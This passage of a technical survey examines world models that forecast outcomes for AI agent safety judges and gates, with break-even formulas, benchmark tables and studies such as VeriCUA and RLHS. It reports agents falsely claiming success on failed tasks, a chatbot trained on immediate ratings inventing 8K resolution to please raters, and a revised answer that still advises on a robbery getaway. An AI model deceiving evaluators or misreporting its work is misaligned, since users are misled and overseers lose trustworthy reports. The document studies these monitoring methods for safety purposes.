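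WebShop transferred poorly because the simulator could not predict which products a search would return. When the simulator started from real search results, the ratio for a GPT-4o agent rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. The equivalent on the file server is to run the harmless command that lists the folder and give the simulator its output.

The simulator also lost accuracy when an agent behaved differently from the one that had produced its training data. In SciWorld, a simulator trained only on GPT-4o's runs had a transfer ratio of 0.49 for the weaker GPT-4o-mini. Training on the same number of runs from four different agents, none of them GPT-4o-mini, raised it to 0.81. This matters for safety because harmful actions tend to be unusual, and records of competent agents contain few of them. A simulator's training data should therefore include runs that went wrong.

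Li and colleagues also tested a gate in WebShop that let an agent complete a purchase only if the simulator predicted success. Every agent bought the right product more often with the gate, but allowing more checks did not always help. GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 18% to 33% with up to two checks per task, but only to 26% with up to 50.

Other people's decisions are much harder to simulate than a program's rules. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, asked models to predict the next board in Diplomacy, a game in which seven players reveal their orders at the same time. GPT-6-Sol predicted 40.5% of the boards exactly when given everyone's orders, but only 7.5% when given one player's. The accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model trained on recorded games fell from 65.1% to 20.8%. A model forecasting how a customer will respond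 to an email also lacks information about the other person's decision, and making the model larger can't supply it.

### The break-even point

None of these scores measures whether such an unreliable simulator makes the judge better or worse, which is what a designer needs to know. That depends on how the judge responds when the forecast leaves out a harm, since a reassuring forecast can make a judge less suspicious than no forecast would.

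Suppose the judge catches a share $b$ of harmful actions unaided. With the simulator, it catches a share $c_1$ of the harms that the forecast reveals and $c_0$ of those that it doesn't. If the simulator reveals a share $s$ of all harms, the judge's recall is:

$$
\text{recall} = s\,c_1 + (1-s)\,c_0
$$

Provided $c_1$ is larger than $c_0$, this exceeds $b$ when:

$$
s > \frac{b - c_0}{c_1 - c_0}
$$

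With the hypothetical values $b = 0.67$, $c_1 = 0.95$ and $c_0 = 0.40$, the simulator has to reveal more than $0.27 / 0.55$, or about 49%, of the harms to improve recall. If it reveals 70%, recall rises from 67% to 78.5%. If it reveals 30%, recall falls to 56.5%.

The result is sensitive to $c_0$. If the judge still catches 60% of the harms that the forecast omits, the break-even point drops to 20%. A designer may be able to raise $c_0$ easily by telling the judge that the forecast could be incomplete, as Xiong and colleagues do with VANGUARD.

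False alarms have a break-even point too. Let $f$ be the judge's false-alarm rate without the simulator, and let $i$ be the share of harmless actions for which the simulator invents a harm. The judge flags a share $d_1$ of those actions and $d_0$ of the other harmless ones. The simulator reduces false alarms when:

$$
i < \frac{f - d_0}{d_1 - d_0}
$$

With the also illustrative values $f = 0.08$, $d_1 = 0.70$ and $d_0 = 0.03$, the simulator can predict harm in at most about 7.5% of harmless cases. The next table applies both sets of numbers to 1,000 actions, 20 of them harmful.

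| Simulator | Harms caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4 | 78 |
| Reveals 70% of harms, invents harm in 5% of harmless cases | 15.7 | 62 |
| Reveals 70% of harms, invents harm in 10% of harmless cases | 15.7 | 95 |
| Always predicts that nothing bad happens | 8.0 | 29 |
| Always predicts harm | 19.0 | 686 |

The last two rows show why a designer has to measure both rates. Either useless simulator looks good on one of them.

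The formulas simplify by treating $c_1$ and $c_0$ as fixed. Harms that a simulator misses are probably also harder than average for the judge to catch, so $c_0$ could be low even if the forecasts don't reassure the judge. A designer can separate the effect of the forecast from the difficulty of the cases by giving the judge the same cases with and without the forecast. The designer also needs to measure $s$ separately. *EnvSimBench* scores are a poor substitute because the benchmark fails a forecast over one wrong timestamp.

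### Errors over several steps

Small errors add up over an emulated run just as they do over a multi-step forecast. At 95% accuracy per step, and if errors are independent, six steps give:

$$
0.95^6 \approx 0.735
$$

If each of six steps is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, the whole run is right about 74% of the time. Without independence, the figure can be anywhere from 70%, if no run contains more than one error, to 95%, if all the errors fall in the same 5% of runs.

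It can be lower still if the accuracy itself declines. An emulator works from its own earlier output, so a mistake at one step becomes a false premise at the next. Ni and colleagues measured this effect in Diplomacy using an F1 score for the predicted pieces. With everyone's orders supplied, GPT-6-Sol scored 96.4% at the fifth step when given the true board at each step and 83.4% when continuing from its own predictions. The decline was smaller in the seven environments of *PatchWorld* (2026), where the word overlap between a language model's predictions and the real observations fell from 0.64 to 0.59 over five steps.

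Error rates also depend on the type of action. Suppose a simulator is 99% accurate on each of five steps that only read information, and 20% accurate on one step that changes the state. The chance that the whole run is correct is $0.99^5 \times 0.20$, or about 19%. Using the average accuracy of 86% for every step would give 40%. The error is also most likely to be in the state-changing step, which matters most to the judge.

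Finally, as with SafePred's repeated attempts, an agent may choose actions because the simulator is wrong about them. Ni and colleagues saw this when an agent used a simulator to pick the best of several orders without knowing the other players' orders. As the number of options grew, the predicted gain rose but the real gain did not.

A gate that forecasts the outcome of a single action from the real current state avoids most of the accumulated simulation error, because each forecast starts from new evidence.

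### Checking a simulator

To measure simulation errors, the harness can save each forecast, record the real diff after the action runs, and have a program or a person compare the two on the facts that the safety rules mention. The comparison should use the recorded state because agents' own reports are unreliable. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that agents claimed success in 45% of their failed airline tasks and 48% of their failed retail tasks. Blocked actions have no real outcome to compare, so the designer has to run a sample of them in a copy of the environment. Otherwise the check would never find blocks caused by forecasts of harm that would not have happened.

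A safety test should score harmful and harmless cases separately, reporting the share of harms the simulator reveals and the share of harmless cases in which it invents one. A single overall score can be high simply because little changes. In Diplomacy, a forecast that the board will stay the same has an F1 of 81.5%, because most pieces don't move. GPT-6-Sol scored 83.3% when it knew only one player's orders, just 1.8 points higher. The test also needs enough harmful cases to estimate the share of harms revealed. If a simulator reveals 30 of 50 harms, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%, so the test can't show that the simulator exceeds a break-even point of 49%. If it reveals 35 of 50, the range is 56% to 81%, which is entirely above 49%.

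**Let the simulator answer "unknown".** A predictive gate can send the agent to look inside `tmp_export_old` only if the simulator admits that it doesn't know the contents. Whether a simulator learns to do so depends on the scoring. As *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) explains, a rule that gives mistakes and abstentions the same score encourages guessing. If a correct prediction earns 1 point, "unknown" earns 0 and a mistake costs $k$ points, guessing pays only when the chance of being right is above:

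$$
p > \frac{k}{1+k}
$$

With $k = 3$, the simulator should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. The designer also has to track how often it answers "unknown", because a simulator that always gives that answer would make no mistakes but would be useless.

The judge needs instructions for handling unknown facts. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) found that agents given uninformative evidence committed themselves on unanswerable questions, although they could recognise that the outcome was unknowable. A single instruction brought their actions back into line with that judgment. The instruction for a safety judge could be never to count an unknown fact as evidence that an action is safe.

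## Checking whether predicted outcomes make agents safer

The break-even point is how often a forecast must reveal harm to improve the judge's verdicts, but a better verdict helps only if it changes what the agent does. On the file server, a world model could output a correct warning that `tmp_export_old` may hold business records. The agent could still delete the folder, or leave it alone and delete another folder of records.

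A designer therefore has three questions to test:

1. Is the prediction right?
2. Does the decision use it?
3. Is the whole run safer?

Suppose the forecast reveals a share $s$ of harms, the agent changes course in a share $u$ of those cases, and the rest of the run stays safe in a share $k$ of those. The share of harms prevented through the forecast is:

$$s \times u \times k$$

The illustrative values 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7 multiply to only 34%, although the world model is right most of the time. For this reason, *Towards Safe World Models* warns against inferring safety from predictive accuracy alone. A good overall result doesn't prove that the forecasts worked either, because a gate that blocked actions at random would also prevent some harm.

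### Advice compared with an enforced gate

Zhao and colleagues tested all three questions. To find out whether whole runs became safer, they ran the same agents in three ways. In slightly adapted notation:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{No prediction:} \quad & a_t = \pi(x_t) \\
\text{Advice:} \quad & \hat r_t = W(x_t, a_t, R), \quad a'_t = \pi(x_t, a_t, \hat r_t) \\
\text{Gate:} \quad & \hat r_t = W(x_t, a_t, R), \quad b_t = G(\hat r_t)
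\end{aligned}
$$

The agent $\pi$ proposes an action $a_t$ in context $x_t$, and the world model $W$ predicts the risk $\hat r_t$ under the safety rules $R$. With advice, the agent decides whether to consult the world model and whether to follow its advice. With the gate, a fixed rule $G$ admits or blocks each eligible action. The agent receives feedback on a blocked action and proposes another, which goes through the same check. In the main comparison, each agent's own model also served as its world model.

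The first environment was HarnessAudit, a set of digital workflows with limits on the tools, records and information flows that an agent may use. Its safety score runs from 0 to 100 and falls with each violation, up to a cap. The completion score gives partial credit. Each cell below shows the safety score, then the completion score.

| Agent model | No prediction | Advice | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
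| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8, 83.6 | 73.4, 84.4 | 85.1, 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5, 88.1 | 70.1, 88.2 | 72.2, 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4, 85.7 | 62.5, 84.2 | 74.5, 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5, 89.8 | 75.1, 83.3 | 78.3, 85.2 |

The gate raised the safety score of all four agents, by 2.7 to 10.1 points. Completion hardly changed for Gemini and fell by 1.2 to 8.4 points for the others. Advice lowered safety for Qwen and GLM and raised it for the other two.

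Some of these differences are probably noise. The researchers also paired the Qwen agent with two other world models and measured a new baseline for each. The agent's three baseline safety scores, all measured without predictions, ranged from 76.8 to 78.8. Advice lowered the score with every world model, by 3.4 to 5.9 points, so this drop is less likely to be noise. The gate raised the score with every world model, by 2.7 to 8.3 points.

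The second environment was IS-Bench, a set of simulated household tasks. Here, each cell gives the percentage of runs in which the agent completed the task, then the percentage in which it completed the task safely, according to the benchmark's checks.

| Agent model | No prediction | Advice | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 77.6, 23.0 | 77.6, 24.2 | 77.6, 22.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 96.2, 20.4 | 96.8, 20.0 | 92.6, 33.0 |
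| GLM-5.3-Flash | 98.7, 28.3 | 96.6, 28.9 | 94.2, 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 97.5, 27.5 | 95.0, 22.0 | 94.0, 26.0 |

Only Gemini did clearly better with the gate, and that gain is uncertain. Its percentages fit 157 scored runs without predictions but only 94 with the gate, so the two figures may cover different tasks. GPT-5.6 Terra's rate of safe completion was 5.5 points lower with advice, even though the agent never consulted the world model in this environment. Forecasts can't have caused that drop, which suggests that the smaller declines for Qwen and Terra under the gate could also be noise.

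The gate may have helped less in the household because safety there often requires an extra step, such as switching off an electric fan before cleaning it. A gate can block the cleaning, but the agent still has to find and carry out a precaution that works. In one run, the agent had to pour water into a mug near a live power strip. The gate blocked the action, and the feedback recommended switching off the strip. The agent tried, but the simulated strip had no working switch. When the agent proposed pouring again, the world model rated the risk at 0.45, although its output still described the strip as live. The gate let the action through because the rating was below the blocking threshold of 0.7, and the run failed both its safety and task checks.

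Advice used far fewer tokens than the gate. The gate used 6.31 times as many tokens as the baseline in the digital workflows and 3.15 times as many in the household tasks. Advice raised average use from about 135,000 to 288,000 tokens per task in the workflows and from about 45,000 to 46,000 in the household tasks.

### Agents that rarely ask, or misuse the answer

Advice had so little negative effect in the household because the agents seldom asked for it. They consulted the world model in 0% to 16% of runs there, compared with 25% to 47% in the digital workflows. After a consultation in the workflows, the agents changed their next proposed action in 88% to 95% of cases, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was only 0% to 20%. These two percentages have different bases and can't be multiplied, but they show that a change of action is poor evidence that the new action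 is safer.

Some agents treated a forecast of zero risk as permission to proceed. In one workflow, an agent drafted a compliance report and queried the world model about filing it. The model predicted no violation and the agent filed the report, but the benchmark recorded a breach of an access rule. Zhao and colleagues chose several such examples to illustrate the problem, not to measure how common it is.

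In an earlier study, *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let agents try actions first in an exact copy of the environment. This removed almost all prediction error, so any failure to benefit had to come from how the agents used the copy. The study measured success, not safety, on four sets of tasks: crossing a frozen lake, navigating rooms, controlling a robot arm and pushing boxes.

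The nine models varied widely in how often they used the copy. Llama 4 Maverick tried at least one action in it in 99.6% of runs, GPT-5 in 20.8% and the smallest Qwen model in 6.6%. For questions about images, the world model was a video generator. GPT-5 never used it, and only the two Llama models used it on more than 10% of questions.

Access to the copy did not reliably help. Average success on the agent tasks fell for six models, rose for two and stayed the same for one, with changes between −8 and +2 percentage points. Qian and colleagues put the misuse of simulated outcomes at about 15%. Agents repeated the same simulations, misread the results or kept revising their plans without acting. They also tended to simulate a single guess to confirm it. The researchers suggest simulating several possible actions and comparing the results, which would also be a sensible instruction for a safety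 judge.

Telling the agents to simulate every action first lowered the success of all nine models by 9 to 25 points. Simulated and real steps counted toward the same limit of 15, which weakens this result as evidence against simulation. GPT-4o-mini averaged 12.3 simulations in 14.4 steps, leaving about two steps for real actions. A gate that runs its forecasts outside the agent's step limit would avoid this problem.

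These are older models, but Zhao and colleagues' consultation rates suggest that newer ones also seldom request forecasts. If a forecast is meant to prevent harm, the harness should request it automatically for actions above a certain level of risk.

### Why high accuracy hid missed risks

To test the predictions themselves, Zhao and colleagues gave seven world models the first part of a recorded run and the next proposed action. Each model had to predict whether a particular action in the run would break a rule. For a horizon of $h$, the correct label was:

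$$y_{t,h} = y_{t+h-1}$$

A horizon of 1 refers to the proposed action and a horizon of 3 to the action two steps later. The test used horizons of up to 6 in the digital workflows and up to 3 in the household. The researchers varied how specific the supplied rules were, and compared direct predictions with predictions made by working through each intermediate step.

They used four metrics. Three were accuracy, precision and recall, with "risky" as the positive class. The fourth, risk consistency, measures whether the model identifies the right danger. Let $\mathcal R$ be the set of actions that are risky or that the model flags, $V_i$ the rules that action $i$ really breaks, and $\hat V_i$ the rules the model names:

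$$
\text{RC} = \frac{\text{number of } i \in \mathcal R \text{ with } \hat V_i \cap V_i \neq \varnothing}{|\mathcal R|}
$$

One shared rule is enough to count as a match. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 actions, 50 are risky. The model flags 25 actions, 15 of them correctly, and names a correct rule for 12 of those 15.

| Metric | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (15 + 940) / 1,000 | 95.5% |
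| Precision | 15 / 25 | 60% |
| Recall | 15 / 50 | 30% |
| Risk consistency | 12 / 60 | 20% |

Accuracy again stays high because most cases are harmless. The real results were similar, with recall and risk consistency dropping sharply after the first step for several models while accuracy stayed fairly stable. But Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agents' environments, kept comparatively stable recall when it predicted risk directly, and some models recovered at later steps in the household setting.

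Working through the intermediate steps did not consistently help. At the sixth step, with the full rules, Qwen3.5-27B was more accurate with this method than with direct prediction but caught fewer risks. A designer who chose between the two methods by accuracy would therefore pick the one that was worse at catching risks.

The test is harder in one way than checking every action with a gate. If the harm needs another action from the agent, the gate can wait for that action and doesn't have to predict the violation several steps early.

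### What happened when the feedback was wrong

To test whether decisions depend on the forecast's content, Zhao and colleagues kept the gate in the digital workflows and altered the feedback in six ways.

| Feedback | Explanation given to the agent | Risk judgment used by the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Original | Original |
| Empty | None | Original |
| Irrelevant | Readable text about something else | Original |
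| Corrupt | Original text with key words garbled | Original |
| Filler | Uninformative text of about the same length | Original |
| Full inversion | Reversed | Reversed |
| Trial run | Based on the observed result | Based on the observed result |

With irrelevant explanations, the Qwen agent's safety score was 88.6, 3.46 points higher than with normal feedback, but its completion score was 71.9, 10.49 points lower. Zhao and colleagues conclude that safety gains can persist without faithful use of the forecast. This is true of the explanation, but the gate still used the world model's original judgment, the forecast's most important conclusion, to decide whether to block an action. The same applies to the empty, corrupt and filler conditions, so none of the four can show that the forecast was worthless.

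For Qwen, the explanation was apparently useful because it helped the agent find an acceptable way to finish the task. An agent that knows only that the gate blocked its action may do less, which lowers completion and gives it fewer chances to break a rule. GLM showed the same pattern with empty, irrelevant and corrupt feedback. But with Gemini, all three lowered both safety and completion, so the wording of the feedback affected its safety.

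The next table covers the conditions that could change the block decision. Each cell shows safety, then completion.

| Agent model | Normal gate | Reversed predictions | Trial-run feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1, 82.4 | 90.1, 13.7 | 84.7, 78.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.5, 77.3 | 87.4, 19.8 | 73.8, 78.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 72.2, 88.2 | 100.0, 4.7 | 82.4, 89.7 |

The reversed predictions produced the highest safety scores because the agents did so little. Most actions proposed in ordinary work are harmless, so a gate that blocks what it should allow stops nearly everything. The sharp drop in task completion also shows that the system relied heavily on whether the predicted outcome was safe or harmful.

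Feedback from trial runs barely changed the safety scores of Qwen and GLM, so errors in predicting immediate effects were probably not their main problem. Some violations may have come from later actions or from effects that the checks did not cover. Gemini's safety score rose by 10.2 points and its completion by 1.5, which strongly suggests that errors in its own predictions had been lowering its scores.

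### Comparing these results with the developers' claims

The gate's success in the digital workflows is consistent with what developers of predictive guards have reported, including the safety gains Chen and colleagues found for SafePred. The disagreement is mostly about how reliable the benefit is and how much of it comes from prediction.

Zhao and colleagues' study is a limited test of specific products because it used general-purpose models with a SafePred-style prompt. Xiong and colleagues trained VANGUARD to make forecasts that help its verdicts, and Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard to keep the details that indicate risk, so weak forecasts from general-purpose models do not prove that these trained models also forecast poorly.

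The developers' tests also favoured blocking more, because many of their cases were attacks or high-risk requests, where stopping the agent is often right. In the digital workflows and household tasks, the agent usually has a legitimate job to finish, so an unnecessary block does more damage.

The best evidence that prediction helps is still that VANGUARD fails more often without it. Removing the forecast only at judging time may overstate its value, since the model had learned to judge with a forecast and may judge poorly without one. But the version trained without forecasting did even worse, so unfamiliar input is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

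In DreamGuard's ablation, prediction made the guard more selective, but there was no sign that it helped detect danger sooner, the benefit claimed for predictive guards. With prediction, DreamGuard intervened before the first harmful step in 34.8% of unsafe runs, compared with 43.2% when it scored only the current state. The version without prediction also raised far more false alarms, so its early interventions may reflect a greater tendency to stop agents.

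Yu and colleagues did not run SeerGuard's action check without its forecast, so their results can't show whether the forecast itself makes agents safer. An enforced gate can clearly reduce violations in some settings, but it is much less certain how much a forecast adds to a good judge behind the same gate.

### Control conditions for a sound test

A test of lookahead should change one part of the system at a time. The most important comparison is between two judges with the same model, rules, blocking threshold and number of attempts, where only one receives a forecast. The other test conditions help explain any difference between the two judges.

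| Condition | What it tests |
|---|---|
| No judge and no gate | How often the agent causes harm or finishes its work by itself |
| Judge and gate without a forecast | How much a current-state check achieves |
| Judge and gate with a forecast | What the forecast adds |
| Forecast taken from a different action, with a new verdict | Whether the verdict depends on a relevant forecast |
| Original block decision with no explanation | What the explanation adds |
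| Explanation with no power to block | Whether the agent acts on the warning voluntarily |
| Random blocks at the same rate | How much safety comes from merely doing less |
| Extra reasoning by the agent, with the same token budget | Whether more thinking would work as well |
| True outcome from a trial run | How much a better forecast could help |

In the mismatched-forecast condition, the judge has to reach a new verdict. If the harness kept the original verdict, the test would have the same weakness as the irrelevant-feedback condition.

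The thresholds also need to give every version the same false-alarm rate on a separate set of harmless actions. Otherwise, one version could catch more harm simply because it blocks more. The main result should be the share of runs that the agent completes safely. The evaluation should also report harm, completion and unnecessary blocks separately. A program or person should check harm against the recorded environment state, since a judge could miss the same violations that the world model misses.

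All conditions should use the same tasks and allow the same number of real actions, with several runs of each task. For independent runs, a rough estimate of the number needed in each condition is:

$$
n \approx 7.84 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}
$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates of unsafe runs, and the factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If a forecast reduced unsafe runs from 30% to 20%, the test would need about 290 runs per condition. Detecting a reduction from 30% to 25% would take about 1,250. Using the same tasks in every condition can reduce these numbers, but repeated runs of one task are not fully independent.

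If the judge does as well without the forecast, the designer can drop the world model and save tokens. If the true outcome helps but the forecast does not, the money is better spent on trial runs or a more accurate world model. If even the true outcome makes no difference, the designer should look at the safety rules, the judge's instructions and what the agent does after the judge blocks an action.

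## Using outcome-informed verdicts to train agents

A gate can stop an agent from deleting `tmp_export_old`, but the agent may propose the same kind of deletion again. Training is meant to change that tendency. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a task many times, and a training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If the judge's verdict is part of the score, the judge's mistakes can affect the agent's later behavior.

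### Scoring after the run

During training, the harness can let the agent delete the invoices on a copy of the server. The judge can then score the run from a diff of the server before and after, without needing a prediction of the deletion itself.

The copy is essential because an agent in training tries actions that nobody anticipated. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, warns that an agent connected to a real delete button could "fire an irreversible action ten thousand times at 3 a.m." The guide allows only sandboxes, imitation services or dry runs during training, and calls for human approval of risky actions in production.

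Simulation is still useful for harm that occurs outside the sandbox or after the run. The sandbox has no customers to react to an email, and the accountant won't look for the invoices until next month.

### From evidence to a cost signal

One round of training could work like this:

1. The harness resets the sandbox, and the agent attempts the same task several times.
2. After each attempt, the harness records the diff and other evidence, before a judge can disturb the environment.
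3. A simulator predicts any relevant harm that the sandbox cannot show.
4. The judge returns a verdict, if possible with a probability of harm and the step where the harm began.
5. The program turns the verdict into a cost $c$ and computes the reward $r = r_{\text{task}} - \lambda c$.
6. The program compares the attempts and adjusts the model.

A common method for the last step is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). In its simplest form, it gives attempt $i$ an advantage equal to its reward minus the average of the $n$ attempts:

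$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j$$

Suppose four attempts all free the disk space and each earn a task reward of 1, but one also deletes the invoices. With $\lambda = 2$, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and −1, and the advantages are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −1.5. If all four had deleted the invoices, every advantage would be zero and the agent would learn nothing from the group.

#### Which step gets the blame

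A single score for the run penalizes the harmless step of listing the folders as much as the deletion. A score based on the final result can also miss differences in timing. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of one agent that refuses a planted instruction at once and another that follows it for several steps before stopping. Their pairwise comparisons let the judge prefer the early refusal.

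This training had mixed effects on tool-using agents. On the AgentHarm benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B's harm score fell from 0.18 to 0.09, while its refusal rate on harmless tasks rose from 13% to 15%. Phi-4's refusal rate on harmless tasks fell from 43% to 19%, but its harm score rose from 0.06 to 0.09.

Telling an agent which step was dangerous may matter less in short runs. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, compared two kinds of warning in small grid worlds. Agents told only that a run contained some danger ended up as safe as agents told the exact step, though sometimes a round later. These agents revised a written list of rules while their model weights stayed fixed, so the result may not hold when weights are trained on sessions with hundreds of tool calls.

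### Live checks before a reward

In *VeriCUA: Learning Proactive Verification for Reliable GUI Agent Rewards*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to decide when it needs more evidence. Their system is separate from the fixed-rule judge of the same name described earlier, and it also assesses task completion, not harm.

The system has two models, a Judge and a Probe. The Judge reads the agent's actions and latest screenshots, writes three to five criteria for success, and marks each as satisfied, violated or unresolved. If the outcome is still uncertain, the Judge sends the unresolved criteria to the Probe, which looks around the live environment and returns screenshots. The Probe gets at most two rounds of 15 steps. In one task, every slide of a presentation needed notes. GPT-5.4, acting as the Judge, asked for a slide-by-slide comparison and never reached a verdict. The trained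 Judge asked the Probe to find a slide without notes, which was enough to establish failure.

The Judge first learned from about 1,270 examples by a larger model, then from its own attempts, which earned these rewards:

| Verdict | Without the Probe | With the Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Unresolved | −1.0 | −1.0 |

If a check always revealed the truth, the Judge's best strategy would be to request one whenever it was less than about 82% sure of its verdict. At $p = 0.82$, the expected score without a check, $1.7p - 0.7$, equals the 0.7 it would earn with one. Abstaining would never be the best choice, because even a wrong verdict scores higher than an unresolved one. This scoring suits a system that must give every run a reward, but it would teach a safety judge to guess about harm it could not examine.

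The designer also has to decide how much to penalize the agent when the judge abstains. Wang, Lu and colleagues give the agent no reward for an unresolved run, the same as for a failure. In safety training, having no penalty could teach the agent to leave as little evidence as possible. Applying the full penalty for a harmful run would punish many harmless runs, since the inspecting judge in Setia and colleagues' browser test left about half of the harmless runs unresolved. A reasonable compromise is to have people check a sample of unresolved runs and scale the penalty by the share that turn out to be harmful. None of the studies here compares these options.

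#### What changed in reward accuracy and training

The table shows how often each judge agreed with the benchmark's own program about whether the agent had succeeded.

| Judge | Desktop | Phone | Web | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroGUI, screenshots only | 71.5% | 73.0% | 51.0% | 65.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with the Probe, untrained | 81.9% | 64.0% | 58.5% | 68.1% |
| 4-billion-parameter Judge, untrained | 73.7% | 73.5% | 61.5% | 69.6% |
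| The same Judge, trained | 82.0% | 77.5% | 62.8% | 74.1% |

The Judge was trained only on desktop tasks. Its agreement on desktop tasks rose from 74.1% with the Probe disabled to 82.0% with two rounds of checks, so the live evidence helped in this test.

Wang, Lu and colleagues then used different judges to train the same agent. They report the percentage of tasks that the agent solved at least once in four attempts, which correspond to these counts:

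| Source of the reward | All tasks (280) | Practised, one app (206) | New, several apps (74) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 123 | 110 | 13 |
| ZeroGUI | 127 | 112 | 15 |
| Untrained Judge with the Probe | 128 | 113 | 15 |
| Trained Judge with the Probe | 132 | 115 | 17 |

The trained Judge's advantage over the untrained one is four tasks, which could easily be chance. The change in reward errors is clearer. During the agent's training, the rate of successful runs wrongly marked as failures was 10.0% with the untrained Judge and 4.6% with the trained one. The trained Judge requested live checks in only 4.3% of its decisions, so most rewards were still based on the screenshots and action history.

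### RLHS: rating advice after its consequences

Some harm happens only after a person acts on what a model tells them. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies this in chatbots that give advice. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a conversation as soon as it ends, so they must guess how the advice will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess. For example, a chatbot that falsely tells a customer that a television has the right screen can still earn a good rating.

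The difference between the two kinds of rating can be written as follows, in simplified notation:

$$
V_{\text{now}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}[U(s, z)], \qquad V_{\text{later}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim W}[U(s, z)]
$$

Here $z$ is the evaluator's state of mind after the conversation, $U$ is how well things turn out for the user, and $s$ is the true state of the world. An immediate rating relies on $b$, the evaluator's belief about $s$, and the chatbot can distort that belief. A hindsight rating relies instead on a world model $W$. If the designer keeps the conversation out of $W$'s input, the chatbot cannot improve the simulated facts by exaggerating. $W$ may still be wrong, but its errors don't depend on what the chatbot said.

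#### The three consultancy tasks

The chatbots advised on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each task had ten categories, such as televisions or Italian restaurants. The chatbot could see three options, each with a price and eight features, while the simulated user had to ask about the features. The user then chose one option or none. In the hindsight version, the evaluator compared two chatbots' services only after the world model had shown whether the choice met the user's requirement.

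Llama-3.1-70B served as the user, the evaluator and the world model. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 comparisons per task and used them to train Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They scored the user's true benefit as 0 for choosing nothing, −1 for an unsuitable choice, and, for a suitable choice, the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

The next table gives the shopping results for Llama-2-7B. PPO and DPO are training methods, and PPO uses a separate model of the evaluator's preferences. Satisfaction also runs from −1 to 1.

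| Method | When the evaluator rated | Satisfaction | True benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | After an outcome simulated by the small chatbot model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | Immediately | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Training on immediate ratings produced a chatbot that users liked but that left them worse off than if they had bought nothing. In one conversation, it claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that no option met the requirement. Restaurants and courses showed the same pattern. Even the small world model removed most of the harm, though it only had to simulate a very simple outcome.

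#### The human experiment

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people for ten shopping scenarios. Half the participants used a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained with hindsight. Each participant had an assigned requirement, asked the chatbot about features or prices, and decided whether to buy. Participants rated the service, then rated it again after buyers learned whether the product was suitable. Buyers could then return the product.

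| Measure | Immediate training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those would not have noticed the problem. The results are strong evidence that simulated outcomes can improve advice, at least when suitability is easy to check. However, the participants were not spending their own money, and the chatbots used prewritten answers.

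RLHS concerns advice, not tool use, but a similar problem could plausibly arise for agents. A judge that reads "I safely freed 14 GB" may reward an agent for deleting invoices. By analogy, the simulator should predict consequences from the recorded actions and state, without reading the agent's account of them.

### Projected events as feedback

The social effects of advice are much less clear than a product feature such as a television's resolution. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to project these effects as a branching series of events. Starting from a request and a draft answer, the model lists events that might follow, then events that might follow those. It labels each event with a likelihood, severity and time scale. The search stops at a set depth or when all the new events are unlikely.

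The system next picks the most likely and serious events, identifies the groups of people they would affect, and writes feedback from each group's point of view. The original model uses this feedback to revise its answer. Sun and colleagues paired revised answers with less preferred ones and used DPO to train the model to produce answers like the revised ones. The trained model answers without running a simulation.

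Most of the detailed results concern revision without training. GPT-4o compared answers to 100 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Against a method in which several models debate the answer, projection had these results with a 13-billion-parameter Vicuna model:

| Benchmark | Projection won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 92% | 6% | 2% |
| SafeRLHF | 76% | 10% | 14% |
| WildGuardMix | 54% | 21% | 25% |

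The method did least well on WildGuardMix, where long stories often disguise the harmful request. Sun and colleagues also wrote 100 prompts with indirect harms and report an improvement of more than 20% in recognising them. After training, the model still won more often than its rivals, but 61% of its AdvBench comparisons with a self-revising model were ties.

In one example, a user asks for software that detects an emissions test and changes the engine's behaviour. The first answer helped with the request. The system then projected an investigation and public anger, similar to what happened in the Volkswagen scandal, and the revised answer advised against the software. In another example, the feedback about a planned robbery was sensible, but the revised answer still told the user how long the getaway driver should wait.

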